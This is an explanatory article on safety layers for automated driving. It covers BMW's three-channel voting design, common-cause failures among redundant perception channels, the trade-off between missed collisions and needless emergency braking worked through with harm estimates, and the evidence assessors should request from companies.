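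BMW has published more of its design. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind its system for motorway traffic jams, which drives at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified version, camera, radar and lidar each feed a separate channel with its own tracker, and BMW trains the channels on separate datasets. Each channel checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. The vote also guards against unneeded stops, because a false alarm in one channel can't trigger the brakes by itself.

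### Failures that two layers share

Werling and colleagues show how much such a design can gain on paper. Suppose the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate miss rates of $p_1=1/1002$, $p_2=2/1002$ and $p_3=3/1002$. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same pedestrian is

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5},$$

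or one in 91,000. Demonstrating this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters, so the assumption of independence saves 99% of the testing.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several layers at once. If something blinds all three channels in one of every 10,000 encounters, the combined miss rate is about ten times higher than the formula predicts. The 1,000 test encounters would have only a 10% chance of including such an event. Even if the test recorded no joint miss, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. The test therefore can't establish that the channels fail independently, which the formula assumes.

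Designers can't assume that layers fail independently just because different teams built them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others repeatedly found correlated failures in supposedly diverse systems. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every design. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night may be hard to detect for two cameras running different software.

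Sharing a tracker or an object label links the two layers' failures more directly. If the tracker loses a pedestrian at the kerb, a learned forecaster can't predict their path, and a worst-case filter using the same tracker can't compute where they could go. A shared label, such as "other" in the Tempe crash, could also cause errors in both layers. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional safety monitors often rely on the perception system's output without checking it.

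*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer can use learned outputs without weakening its guarantee if they come from functions independent of the one it guards. A layer that guards against missed obstacles can therefore use the main system's lane detection, but it then has no protection against lane-detection errors. A third channel can also help when the first two fail together. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), faults that affected two channels at once led to more collisions in three of the architectures compared. Adding a third channel with limited capabilities made the car better able to keep driving.

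### Weighing missed conflicts against unneeded stops

Every threshold for intervening trades missed collisions against unnecessary braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both rates for a last-resort brake. In tests with crossing road users, the brake missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and activated in 1.12% of the trials that needed no braking.

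Because real conflicts are rare, even a 1.12% false-alarm rate can produce far more unneeded stops than needed ones. If 100 of every million encounters are real conflicts, the brake responds to 76 of them and makes about 11,200 unneeded stops, almost 150 for every needed one. The number of unneeded stops in traffic would probably be lower, because most encounters there are less ambiguous than a test crossing.

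A hypothetical, more cautious setting misses only 5% of conflicts but stops needlessly in 5% of other encounters. Per million encounters, it prevents 19.2 more collisions than the previous setting and adds about 38,800 unneeded stops. It is worthwhile only if an unneeded stop does less than about 1/2,000 of the harm of a missed conflict.

To estimate that harm, an engineer can follow the approach of Werling and colleagues, who multiply the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of bad behaviour, a collision and an injury. Suppose a car follows one second behind and 10% of its drivers take 1.5 s to react, while the rest react in time. Both cars can brake at 6 m/s². From 12 m/s, a slow driver hits the stopped car at about 8.5 m/s. From 20 m/s, the closing speed is 9 m/s. Let harm grow with the square of impact speed, and count a rear-end collision between cars as a tenth as harmful as hitting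 a pedestrian at the same speed. For a share $s$ of stops with a car close behind, the harm of an unneeded stop from 12 m/s, relative to a missed pedestrian, is

$$s\times0.1\times0.1\times\frac{8.5^2}{12^2}\approx0.005\,s.$$

The next table gives the harm from the 38,800 extra stops, counted in pedestrian collisions at the car's original speed:

| Speed and traffic | Harm added by unneeded stops | Harm avoided |
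|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s, car close behind in 5% of stops | 9.7 | 19.2 |
| 12 m/s, car close behind in 50% of stops | 97 | 19.2 |
| 20 m/s, car close behind in 5% of stops | 3.9 | 19.2 |
| 20 m/s, 5%, with real conflicts ten times rarer | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The cautious setting is better in light traffic and much worse in heavy traffic. Higher speed favours braking because it makes hitting a pedestrian far more harmful but hardly changes the closing speed of the rear-end crash. But faster roads usually have fewer pedestrians, which can reverse the result, as the last row shows. If the follower is a motorcyclist, who is about as exposed as a pedestrian, the harm from unneeded stops is ten times higher. The calculation leaves out chain collisions, which *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) attributes to delays that accumulate from one driver to the next.

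These results suggest that a filter should vary its threshold with the situation. It can measure the gap behind the car and, when another vehicle is close, start braking earlier and more gently. It shouldn't wait for stronger evidence, because that would leave the pedestrian less protected in heavy traffic.

An example in ISO 21448, a standard covering hazards that arise without a hardware or software fault, uses the simpler limit that an emergency brake may not activate needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls this benchmark conservative because many unneeded stops cause no collision. The benchmark is easy to apply, but it leaves out the pedestrians whom a more sensitive brake would save.

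### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An assessor can't repeat this calculation without the company's data. The most useful items are:

| Evidence | What the company should provide | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural assumptions | Limits on speed, acceleration and reaction time for each type of road user, and the traffic rules assumed | Limits that change when a label changes |
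| Share of driving in which people violate them | Number of violations and of all encounters, by road type and speed | Leaving out people whom the tracker lost |
| Response in those cases | Collisions and impact speeds with the filter on and off | Tests in which everyone stays within the limits |
| Intervention rates | Hard and gentle interventions per hour, the share that were needed, and the gap to the vehicle behind | Counts without driving hours |
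| Shared components | Sensors, trackers, labels, maps and training data used by both layers, and the number of joint misses | Multiplying miss rates without testing for common causes |

For the third item, *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a suitable kind of test, in which other road users start conflicts that require urgent evasive action. The assessor should ask for scenarios both within and beyond the filter's stated limits.

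As with simulated disengagements, a company should not use the forecaster under test to judge whether an intervention was needed. If the other road user's later movement doesn't make this clear, the company should report the case as uncertain.

Measuring a false-alarm rate also requires enough data. The last-resort brake was also tested behind braking vehicles, where it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But only 18 trials needed no braking, and it braked in four of them, so its true false-alarm rate there could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends counting false alarms per unit of driving time, and notes that the 50 minutes of validation driving in nuScenes are too few to measure a rate as low as one an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a filter makes fewer than one unneeded hard stop per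 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of driving without an unneeded hard stop, all with the thresholds it intends to use.
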